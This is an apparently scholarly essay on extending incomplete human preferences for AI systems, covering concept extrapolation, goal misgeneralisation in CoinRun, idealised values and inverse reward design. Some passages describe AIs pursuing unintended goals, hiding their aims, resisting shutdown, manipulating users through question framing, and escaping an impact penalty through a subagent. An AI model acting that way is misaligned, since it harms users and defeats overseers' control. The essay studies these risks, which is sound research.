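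Armstrong uses American secession as a historical example. As he reads it, the US constitution seemed to rule out secession but left open whether the president could actively prevent it, because the question had never come up. President James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to prevent it. Both positions extended existing precedents. Some lawyers would say that one reading was better, which would make the case less clear-cut than Armstrong suggests. But if he is right, neither president could have worked out what to do by studying the precedents for longer, and the choice was between a divided country and a war.

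### Generating extensions and choosing among them

*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes Aligned AI's plan, in which the AI keeps every extension of its reward data that is consistent with training and then picks a safe one. Armstrong has worked mainly on generating the extensions, partly because that has to happen first and partly because there may be no unambiguous way to choose among them.

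The full set of candidates is far too large to list. On AXRP, Armstrong illustrated this with images of one handwritten digit above another. In the labelled images, either both digits are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but every curve of each digit is also a feature that would predict the label. If the AI then receives unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1, it can infer that the upper and lower digits vary separately and that these two candidates are worth keeping. Images that recombined the left and right halves of digits would lead it to keep different candidates. Similarly, Ana's assistant could learn from data about other people's weeks with the implant that free time and sleep vary separately, but not which of the two she cares about.

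The result also depends on what the AI extends. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* considers someone who has seen only a few dogs, for whom "is it small and black?" is a good test. If she applies that test to the wider world, she will classify black rocks as dogs and white poodles as something else. If she instead looks for other things like the dogs she has seen, she will arrive at the usual concept. This is a reason to keep Ana's examples as well as any rule learned from them. An AI following a rule about free hours would recommend the implant, but all of Ana's examples are of weeks in which she slept.

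The AI can choose among candidate reward functions by asking a person, or it can maximise a cautious mixture of them. Suppose it has learned from videos of happy people, and the data fit both "make people happy" (R₁) and "make videos of happy people" (R₂). Armstrong suggests maximising log R₁ + log R₂. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the AI cannot neglect either goal, and Armstrong expects many videos but also many happy people. He compares this to the diminishing returns in what people value. Few people could say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but most answers they might give don't lead to a world without art or a world without people.

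The formula needs a zero point, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. For Ana, we can choose a floor, measure each value as its height above it, and rule out any option that falls below the floor under one of the functions. Maximising the sum of the logarithms is then the same as maximising the product of the three heights:

| Option | Floor at −5 | Floor at −20 |
|---|---|---|
| A: present routine | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 |
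| B: shorter week | 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 | 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 |
| C: implant | ruled out by u2 | ruled out by u2 |
| D: assistant writes to friends | 17 × 14 × 5 = 1,190 | 32 × 29 × 20 = 18,560 |

Either floor protects Ana from the operation. But the assistant writes her letters only with the lower one, and her preferences don't determine where the floor should be. Armstrong told AXRP that conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method" and that it doesn't really work when two candidates are exactly opposed, since no outcome then satisfies both to any degree.

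### Lions, tanks and coins

Aligned AI first posed the problem with photographs. All the lions in the training set are in deserts and all the huskies are in snow, so a classifier can get every label right by looking at the background. The AI should produce one classifier for the animals and another for the landscapes, although the labels fit both equally well. The two would disagree about a photograph of a lion in snow, and a person could then say which was right. Franklin and colleagues mention a real case of this kind of mistake, in which a medical system seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them.

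In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story about a military tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained an image model on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones. The model separated the training images perfectly but failed on new images without this bias. In a random sample of 30 new images, most of those it rated most tank-like contained no tank. Their algorithm then used the unlabelled images to find a second candidate classifier. From the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most, a person could see that one tracked brightness and the other tracked tanks. The write-up reports no accuracy figures, and when a reader asked how the algorithm worked, the reply pointed to a forthcoming paper.

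In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended.

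Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training data fit either colour or shape as the goal, so the preference for colour came from the agent's network. The maze is closer to a gap than CoinRun is, because people would have no strong view about whether colour or shape was correct, whereas everyone agrees that the CoinRun player should fetch the coin.

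Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the agent with an algorithm they call ACE. They first trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. ACE received the same kind of training, with examples of situations that did and didn't bring a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, recorded the first 50 steps of each, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. For the full version, a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin, and the agent practised for 100,000 more steps on the new levels, using that candidate as its reward. The researchers tested on 50,000 levels:

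| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: moves right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE after a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Agents often pick up the coin by accident, which is why the baseline is high, so the last column is the most informative. ACE's lead also reflects a change in the agent's goal. In one level, the standard agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back to collect it.

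Armstrong and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as solvable, which is a strong claim for this evidence. The final agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised on the new kind of level, so some of its gain may have come from practice. A person's choice between two candidate rewards also gave it new reward information, even if only a single bit, although Armstrong and colleagues write that it used none in the new environment. The algorithm is proprietary, and Fortune (2023) reported that a patent was pending and that investors had valued the company at $24 million, so its founders had a commercial interest in the claim.

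Changing the training data also works and is simpler. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and his co-authors spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But the designers had to know in advance that position was the feature to vary. ACE avoids this requirement by finding the ambiguity from unlabelled data, so a person only has to recognise the right answer.

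That person already knew the answer. If the assistant showed Ana one picture of a week with 56 extra hours and another of her body as it is now, she might not have an answer.

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* questions the term "misgeneralization". The primates who invented condoms never really had a concept of genetic fitness, so they were not misapplying one. Similarly, the CoinRun agent may never have had the goal of fetching a coin. If so, the agent has no such goal to extend correctly, and any extrapolation has to start from the designers' data, as ACE does.

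### Later work on concepts that split

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether a neural network represents a concept consistently. It divides the data into several regimes and tests whether the direction that represents the concept in one regime also works in another. The "fragmentation score" is the share of ordered pairs of regimes in which the direction from the first does no better than a random baseline in the second. With three regimes there are six such pairs, so if the direction fails to transfer in two of them, the score is 1/3. A score of 0 means the direction always transfers, and 1 means it never does. A pair counts as a failure unless a statistical test shows success, so small samples push the score up. A test like this could warn designers that a network's concept has splintered, but it would not show which version the user would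 want.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that collecting more preference data won't help when AI changes what a concept means. For example, developers might train a system to value transparency, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Once systems can produce clear explanations that are false, "transparency" could mean either clear explanation or faithful explanation. "Consent" could similarly mean either explicit approval or a decision free of manipulation. New data that uses the old terms cannot distinguish between these meanings.

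This is a good reason not to rely on labels alone, but the conclusion seems too strong. People can learn a new distinction and then label examples with it, much as the person in the tank experiment did after seeing two pictures. It is harder to find a clear but false explanation to show them. Ana's yes to the implant would count as consent in the old sense, but she could judge whether it counted in the new sense only if she knew how the assistant chose her sources.

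### Whether fetching tea requires human values

Armstrong argues that limiting a very capable AI to modest tasks would not avoid these problems, because no task is modest enough. Even making a cup of tea affects the world, if only through chaotic effects on the weather and on which people happen to meet. A superintelligent AI could foresee some of those effects and would have to decide which are acceptable. It could not judge them by physical size. Slightly unbalancing the Earth would make the planets' orbits deviate significantly within a billion years, while killing everyone would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. What counts as a large or dangerous effect depends on what people care about. Armstrong therefore thinks that an AI that can tell which trade-offs are acceptable when making tea knows so much about human values that very little remains to define full alignment.

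Formal substitutes for values can also fail in new situations. Turner's penalty on changes in attainable utility tracks an AI's power in typical situations, but not in extreme ones. Armstrong constructed a situation in which the penalty fails to restrain an AI because the AI acts through a subagent.

Rohin Shah thought the argument established only a weak conclusion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a lot of information about human values, and a superintelligent AI would certainly contain more. But an AI could do what a well-motivated person would do in its position, which requires ordinary knowledge of people rather than an answer to every exotic philosophical case. Armstrong asked what the AI should do if its actions would determine which of two advanced AI designs gets deployed, when both would lead the world into unprecedented situations. Shah answered that it should tell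 its user and help her decide. If her answer depended on the order of the questions, it should ask how she would like to be questioned. If that also failed to settle the matter, it could pick at random or take an average. He expected such cases to be rare, solvable by deferring to people, or not very important.

The middle part of this answer suits Ana. Her view of the implant may depend on whether she hears first from a friend or a surgeon, but she can at least decide whom to hear from. Picking at random would be much harder to defend, since the implant's utility is 40 under u1 and −100 under u2.

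Another reader compared two instructions Alice might give an assistant. She might ask it to help as much as possible without risking anything she would consider catastrophic, and always allow it to do nothing. Or she might ask it to turn all her preferences into a utility function and maximise that in every situation, however bizarre. The reader thought a conscientious assistant could follow the first instruction, but that the second would be extremely hard to follow and likely to fail badly after a single misunderstanding. He also doubted that avoiding harm requires a nearly complete list of values. He suggested that an AI could learn from videos what people generally regard as uncontroversial and restrict itself to that. More complicated norms would require more videos, but making the AI follow them would be no harder.

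Armstrong replied that useful actions have both good and bad effects, so the AI has to weigh them. The reader acknowledged that a very cautious AI might never do anything, and proposed that it ask people about promising plans that look doubtful.

I think the two sides are partly answering different questions.

Ana's assistant could recognise that the implant lies outside her domain of validity without knowing what it is worth to her, and that would be enough for the assistant to leave it alone. The letters are harder because many people let software draft their messages, so general norms might class option D as uncontroversial, although it is Ana's worst option under u3. To avoid that mistake, the assistant would need to know something particular about her.

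Shah conceded one advantage of knowing people's values more fully. Suppose someone threatens to torture a huge number of simulated people unless Ana hands over her money. If she isn't sure how much simulated suffering matters, she is easier to blackmail than someone who has settled the question. An assistant that only tries to do what she wants has the same uncertainty.

### How well people extend their own values

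Armstrong is hopeful about value extrapolation partly because, he claims, people already do it "in non-stupid ways". He is more cautious in the introduction to his *Concept Extrapolation* series, where he writes that people have this skill "to a certain degree" and that an aligned AI would need more of it. On AXRP, he said there are examples of such extensions both succeeding and failing in practice.

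His favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the statement in 1776 didn't intend this, but he sees the connection as relatively direct. However, the US constitution didn't protect women's right to vote until 1920, and opponents of women's suffrage also claimed to be faithful to the founders. We judge the outcome a success using values that it helped to form, and a society that had extended the statement differently might be just as pleased with its own result.

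Secession is a harder test because two presidents extended the same precedents in opposite directions, and neither reading was stupid. The war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers and ended slavery. Sensible people can extend their principles carefully and still disagree about something this serious, so avoiding stupidity is a low standard for a very powerful AI.

Armstrong limits his claim to cases where people have to carry out their plans. People usually act slowly and have little power individually, so others can object before much harm is done. An AI that acted at once on someone's first idea would remove those checks. He also thinks that when people go wrong, they are more likely than AIs to extend their values into something actively evil, whereas AIs are more likely to be lethally indifferent.

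Some of the successes also depended on luck. Armstrong notes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear line between humans and other animals. The fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear, and the concept would be much harder to extend if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. New technology can produce such borderline cases faster than history did. He mentions the option of not creating them. For Ana, this would mean that nobody offers her the implant, which would leave her 34 units a week worse off if u1 turns out to be correct.

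## What the user would want after reflection

Ana's assistant could try to work out what she would say about the implant if she knew all the facts and had thought about them for as long as she liked, instead of asking her now. This is idealisation, which replaces what a person wants now with what she would want after some process of learning and reflection. Christiano's definition of alignment already relies on a mild form of it. Stronger forms are meant to correct for what she doesn't know and also to evaluate every outcome, including those about which she has no view.

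### Full-information accounts

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed about herself and her circumstances. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know that he is dehydrated and would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

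Lonnie already wants to feel better, so information only has to correct his beliefs about how. For Ana, information would have to create a preference where she had none. One objection, which David Sobel made in the 1990s, is that some facts about a life can be learned only by living it. The informed Ana would have to know what ten years without sleep are like, and what it is like to sleep every night and never have known anything else. If she lives the two lives in turn, the first changes how she experiences the second. If we erase her memory in between, she has to recover both sets of memories at the end and compare them in a state of mind that no person has ever been in.

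Connie Rosati objects that what Ana can appreciate in a life depends on her character, which so many new experiences would change. The resulting person may know far more than Ana but still lack authority over her, because Ana may have no reason to adopt that person's wishes.

### What the procedures take in and return

Alignment researchers turned the same idea into a goal for an AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B. To find someone's volition, the AI uses everything it knows, including what it knows about his mind (perhaps a complete readout of his brain state), to produce an interpretation of what he would want. Yudkowsky calls the process that produces this interpretation the "dynamic" and admits that it is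 "something complicated".

Applied to humanity, Yudkowsky's dynamic extrapolates what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It then acts where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. People's extrapolated wishes might first be to replace the dynamic with a better one, or with something else entirely.

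Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of what a person would want. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now, and it ranges from wishes he would readily agree with to ones he would find incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should stay at short distances, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering.

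Where spread is high, Yudkowsky's AI keeps options open and waits for people to decide. If spread and muddle are both too high, a young AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down, instead of guessing. The AI also gives more weight to warnings from our distant future selves than to their encouragement. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop people destroying it. Later in the same document, however, he made his rules about influence optional because they might make a poor first design too hard to replace.

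Nick Bostrom calls this family of proposals indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made one version precise. He starts with a mathematical description of a person's brain and imagines that person deliberating at great length in a simulated environment with enormous computing power. The utility function she eventually writes down becomes the AI's goal. Christiano didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

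### Two orders, two endpoints

All of these procedures put Ana, or a model of her, in situations far outside her domain of validity, such as having a thousand years to think or remembering lives she never led. Dai's point that people's judgement has passed tests only on a narrow range of inputs therefore applies to the reflection itself.

We can treat reflection as a function that takes Ana's partial utility function and an ordered list of arguments and experiences, and returns an extension of that utility function. If it returned the same extension for every order, the phrase "what Ana would want after reflection" would need no further detail.

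Suppose the two items on the list are honest accounts of what permanent surgery does to people and of how friends feel when they learn that software wrote their letters. If Ana hears about surgery first, she may conclude that remaining the person she is matters most, decide that the letters don't threaten that, and end at u2. If she hears about the letters first, she may conclude that the attention she gives people matters most. By that standard the implant is only slightly worse than her present routine, because it would put her out of step with her friends' days, and she ends at u3. She hears the same two accounts either way, but the assistant should write her letters under u2 and arrange the shorter week under u3.

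The implant is worse than her present routine under both endpoints, so reflection would settle that question if these were the only orders. It would not settle whether to write the letters, which are worth 9 under u2 and 0 under u3, while the shorter week is worth 6 under both. An assistant that averaged the endpoints would write the letters only if more than two thirds of the orders led to u2, and it isn't clear how anyone would count the orders.

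Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He writes that different versions of Fred would probably write different AIs after years of study, and that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different stable endpoints or might all converge. His preference for warnings would keep the assistant from writing Ana's letters, since at one endpoint she objects to that. But this caution comes from the designer's rule, not from Ana's reflection alone.

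### Which reflection counts

Joe Carlsmith (2021) discusses the difficulty at length in *On the limits of idealized values*. He criticises idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after idealisation. "Because" means that her idealised attitudes make the thing valuable for her and are not just a good way to detect value it already had.

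Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its program. We could make Clippy much more intelligent and check that the slot stayed the same, but idealisation would add little because we could just read the slot. People have no such slot. Reflection might bring out a preference that Ana already has, but where she has none, it creates one, so we can't test the result by checking whether her values were preserved.

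Carlsmith lists eight cases in which reflection might change what a person wants, including a man who cares for a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, someone who holds inconsistent moral intuitions, and someone who wishes she didn't want her colleague to suffer. Only the puppy case is a straightforward mistake about how to get what one wants. In most of the others, the person has conflicting attitudes, and there must be some way to decide which should prevail. This is easy to overlook because the usual examples are so persuasive.

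A mind with full information would be nothing like a person, although full information seems the most natural way to decide what the user would want, since it leaves nothing more to learn from the world. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines. The light computes something that galaxy Joe can't explain, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he had gone through the same enhancement, but that doesn't show galaxy Joe is right, because successful brainwashing would also make him agree.

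Information also doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, would turn her into an egoist. She can't tell from this whether her ideal self has read it. One test for manipulation, which Carlsmith credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman, is whether the same method of persuasion would have worked for any message. If so, it looks like manipulation. But this test wrongly flags people's attachment to whichever town they grew up in, and it may miss some dangerous ideas that persuade only because of their content.

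Perhaps Ana should choose the procedure herself. She might ask to reflect calmly, with good friends, and to hear about surgery before letters. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about the implant. Letting her choose also treats her views about reflection as infallible, although she could reasonably reject a way of reflecting because it led her to give up something she cherished.

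She could instead ask which procedure an idealised Ana would choose, but that is circular unless we already know how to idealise her. Requiring Ana to approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help either, because she will be glad of the order she got whether she heard about surgery first and ended at u2 or heard about the letters first and ended at u3. Carlsmith makes the same objection, that self-ratification is too easy to achieve.

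He takes seriously the reply that none of this matters much. Most procedures may converge, and even if they don't, his possible idealised selves may still agree about a lot. Few of them are likely to want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can call those things mistakes without choosing among the selves. Ana's possible idealised selves might likewise agree about the implant but not about the letters.

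In his reply to the essay, Christiano accepts that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good but defends it as a heuristic. People busy fending off catastrophe could hand hard questions to a version of themselves with more time and safety. He would proceed in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. He adds that even the simple steps involve value judgements, because how the process starts may affect the final balance between a person's conflicting desires. Small steps would make it easier for Ana to notice that she was heading towards u2, but u3 would be just as reachable from where she began.

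### Whether there is a right extension

A realist about value would say that the implant would be good or bad for Ana whatever she thinks, so there is a right way to extend her utility function. On this view, her gap is a kind of ignorance, her own rather than the assistant's. If one order of arguments leads her to u2 and another to u3, at least one of those results is wrong. Realism explains why people agonise over such choices as if they could get them wrong, and why more reflection seems better than less even for someone whose wants are already consistent.

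The realist still has to explain how anyone could tell which order went wrong. Carlsmith distinguishes realists who think idealised attitudes always converge on the truth from those who think they may not. If the first group is right, Ana's two endpoints show that her reflection wasn't yet ideal, and the assistant should keep looking. If the second group is right, even perfect reflection might leave her wrong, and the assistant would have no better method.

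An anti-realist denies that there is any such fact, apart from what follows from Ana's own attitudes. If those attitudes allow both u2 and u3, neither is a mistake. This view fits her preferences, which seem to have been incomplete from the start, and it doesn't commit anyone to facts about implants that no evidence could reveal. But it gives reflection less authority. If both endpoints are permissible, it is hard to see why Ana should defer to either instead of deciding today.

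Carlsmith, who leans towards anti-realism, accepts this. He treats his idealised selves as advisers he may ignore, and he thinks some choices create a person's values rather than reveal existing ones. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self even if every idealisation procedure led to it. If Carlsmith is right, an assistant that computes Ana's idealised wishes and acts on them has made a choice that was hers to make.

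One reader suggested treating idealisation as an interim theory until people understand what morality is. Nobody now defines mathematical truth as whatever an idealised version of oneself would believe, but that definition might have worked well enough when people were more confused about mathematics. Carlsmith once held a similar view. He reasoned that, whichever theory is true, reflecting as well as one can is all one knows how to do. He now doubts that "reflecting as well as one can" refers to a single procedure, which is a problem for both realists and anti-realists.

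An anti-realist can still care a great deal about how an AI fills a gap. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes philosophy as largely extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as deciding whether morality permits medical experiments on pigs. Even if no extension is objectively correct, people may want an AI to extend concepts the way they would, though they don't fully understand how they do it. In that case, the AI would need something closer to an upbringing in a human tradition than to training in mathematics.

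A critic replied that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their ways of doing it must be wrong. Designers would have to impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce all of them, and the critic found neither acceptable. It is also unclear whose reflection counts. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points out that if "real" values are those a mind would reach in reflective equilibrium, where its principles and its judgements about cases fit together, then the AI has real values too, and the AI can't be sure that its values match any human's.

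### Distrusting one's own extrapolations

Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of posts on reducing Goodhart's law, shares Armstrong's view that human preferences are under-defined but is less eager to turn them into a utility function. People don't want an AI to pursue the extreme values that a model of them might assign to bizarre situations. In the discussion of his posts, he and a reader agreed that this reluctance is a meta-preference. An AI that is good at learning meta-preferences could learn this one from people, so designers wouldn't have to add it as a separate rule.

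A user's own preferences could limit how far an assistant should idealise them. If Ana doesn't want anyone to act on conclusions she would reach only after a thousand years of argument, an assistant that respects her wishes has a reason to stop extrapolating much sooner.

The reader then suggested that people implicitly trust their own future preferences in strange situations because they have no alternative. They could trust an AI for similar reasons, the reader argued, if it imitated human thinking or if it was transparent and did human-like things for human-like reasons. Steiner disagreed, saying he wouldn't trust his own evaluations in such situations, least of all if someone had picked the situations to make his evaluations strange. He would trust a good AI to examine such situations and then avoid them.

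The reader agreed about situations picked that way, but replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new things. For now, Ana can stay with her routine or the shorter week. If her job disappeared and only the implant and the letters remained, her distrust of strange verdicts would apply to both, so it wouldn't help rank them.

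### How human-like an agent's motives need to be

If nobody can fully specify what Ana would want after reflection, it matters whether an assistant needs to share those values at all. Carlsmith considers a version of this question in an essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be. He responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training. They argue that when such an AI becomes more capable or meets unfamiliar inputs, the same drives lead to behaviour people did not want, with catastrophic results.

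Carlsmith thinks the argument assumes that an AI's values have to be exactly right. He agrees that they would have to be if people trusted the AI to optimise the whole future and it didn't accept correction, since extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values may produce a world with almost nothing that people care about. But he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI, and would aim instead for one that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

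An AI can use its values to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones without trying to maximise anything. Image classifiers often label unfamiliar photographs correctly, even though they recognise cats in somewhat inhuman ways and can be fooled by special images that would fool no person. Searching for the most cat-like image would be far more likely to expose flaws in their concept of a cat than classifying ordinary photographs. Similarly, one AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is less predictable, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a case that matters and the difference leads it to do something catastrophic.

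By this analogy, Ana has some protection. An assistant with a slightly odd idea of consent could still recognise that it shouldn't book an irreversible operation she hasn't agreed to, whichever utility function she would end up with. Carlsmith also notes that AI systems at the time behaved reasonably well on many inputs unlike their training data. That evidence doesn't rule out an AI that behaves well because it is hiding its aims, which he treats as a separate and serious risk. An AI that wants some outcome badly enough may also find a harmful route that none of its prohibitions cover, or decide that the outcome matters more than the prohibition. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in systems more intelligent than people.

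In his follow-up essay on philosophy, Carlsmith describes a case where a rough match may not be good enough. A very capable AI could predict how a person would respond to each way of putting a question. If it knows that she will give one answer when asked one way and the opposite answer when asked another, it can't ask her whether it is manipulating her, because the way it asks may itself be manipulative. He thinks that people's concept of manipulation is underdeveloped for such cases, and that getting it badly wrong could be an existential catastrophe.

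Ana's assistant is already in this position, on a small scale, when it decides whether to tell her about surgery or letters first. It can avoid choosing the order that suits it without knowing whether u2 or u3 is correct. But it has to put one topic first, and to choose fairly it needs a view about which influences on her are legitimate.

Carlsmith would teach AIs such judgements with good human examples, better methods for people to evaluate philosophical reasoning, and experiments on how AIs behave when they reflect. The critic of his essay doubted that human evaluations would stay reliable against an AI powerful enough to exploit their weaknesses. Carlsmith himself acknowledges that in philosophy no later measurement shows which evaluations were right.

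## Keeping every utility function that fits the evidence

If neither more data nor more reflection singles out one extension of Ana's utility function, her assistant could keep all the candidates and look for a way to act on the whole set. How it should act depends on what the set represents. If the problem is ignorance, one candidate is correct and the set describes the assistant's uncertainty about which one. If the problem is a gap in Ana's preferences, no single candidate is correct, and the whole set may be the best description of those preferences.

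### Reading a stated reward in its context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the uncertainty reading. In its example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to encounter lava, so her reward function includes no penalty for it. If the robot takes the function literally, it may later drive into lava.

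Inverse reward design instead treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind. People interpret speech similarly. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all."

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let s be the weights Alice stated and w the weights that represent what she wants. Let f(s) be the average features of the behaviour that s produces in the training environment. A competent designer tends to state weights that lead to good behaviour there, so

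P(s | w) = exp(β w·f(s)) / Z(w),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·f(s′)) over every set of weights s′ that she could have stated, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's beliefs about w after seeing s:

P(w | s) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·f(s)) / Z(w).

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of f is zero for every set of weights Alice could have stated. Changing the lava weight in w therefore changes neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the weights are independent in the robot's prior, seeing her function makes its beliefs about grass more precise but leaves its beliefs about lava unchanged.

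Ana's three candidate functions can take the same form. Each gives a week 5 units plus one for each extra level of free time, and then adds a weight for the implant (C) or for letters the assistant writes (D):

| Function | Weight on the implant | Weight on the letters |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | −140 | −3 |
| u3 | −37 | −12 |

Her present routine (A) and the shorter week (B) involve neither, so these two weights are as unconstrained as the robot's weight on lava.

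Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One used a small random sample of those functions. The other treated the behaviour that Alice's function produces in training as if she had demonstrated it, and applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to it.

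Experiments in 2017 tested the method on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. In the simpler tests, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it saw only 50 numbers for each cell, and Alice had set rewards only for the target, dirt and grass. In both kinds of test, robots that used inverse reward design with cautious planning entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains processed the map first. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The cautious robot did worse because the classifier transformed the features nonlinearly, which made it harder to infer which rewards fitted Alice's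 function.

One version used two sensors that always agreed in training but not in the test, like the features in Armstrong's work on value extrapolation. In the test, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified.

The prior limits what the method can do. If the features were red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would come close to what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) is less restrictive, requiring only a prior over the true reward functions and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. But an assistant whose prior contains no function that takes Ana's body into account will be confident about the implant for the wrong reason.

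### Means, worst cases and the zero point

The robot still needs a rule for acting on its posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so it ignores how much the candidates disagree. They instead used a worst-case rule, which scores each option by its lowest value under any candidate sampled from the posterior.

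With equal weights on u1, u2 and u3, the two rules recommend different options for Ana:

| Option | Mean | Worst case | Worst case relative to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present routine | 5 | 5 | −7 |
| B: shorter week | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| C: implant | −19 | −100 | −109 |
| D: assistant writes to friends | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice | D | B | D |

The last column shows a weakness of the worst-case rule: its choice can depend on where we set the zero point of each utility function, which is only a convention. If we subtract D's value from every entry in each column of Ana's original table, D is worth 0 under all three functions and every other option is worth less than 0 under at least one, so the rule chooses D. If we subtract C's values instead, the rule chooses the implant. The mean rule chooses the same option in every case.

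If we set an option's utility to zero under every candidate, that option will therefore win unless another option beats it under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, including the robot's starting position and its average behaviour in training. The average behaviour worked best, perhaps because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. Ana's domain provides a similar reference point, since the three functions agree on A and B. If we set either to zero, the rule chooses B.

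The shorter week is worth 6 under every candidate, so under the worst-case rule the assistant will recommend an unfamiliar option only if it is worth more than 6 under all of them. But if the assistant kept every extension of Ana's utility function, each unfamiliar option would be terrible under at least one of them, and she would never get anything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. A useful worst-case rule therefore needs some prior judgement about which extensions to take seriously.

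### An assistant that has finished learning

An uncertain machine could let the person decide. Assistance games, which Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley developed, model a person and a machine that share one utility function. Only the person knows it, and the machine learns about it from her behaviour.

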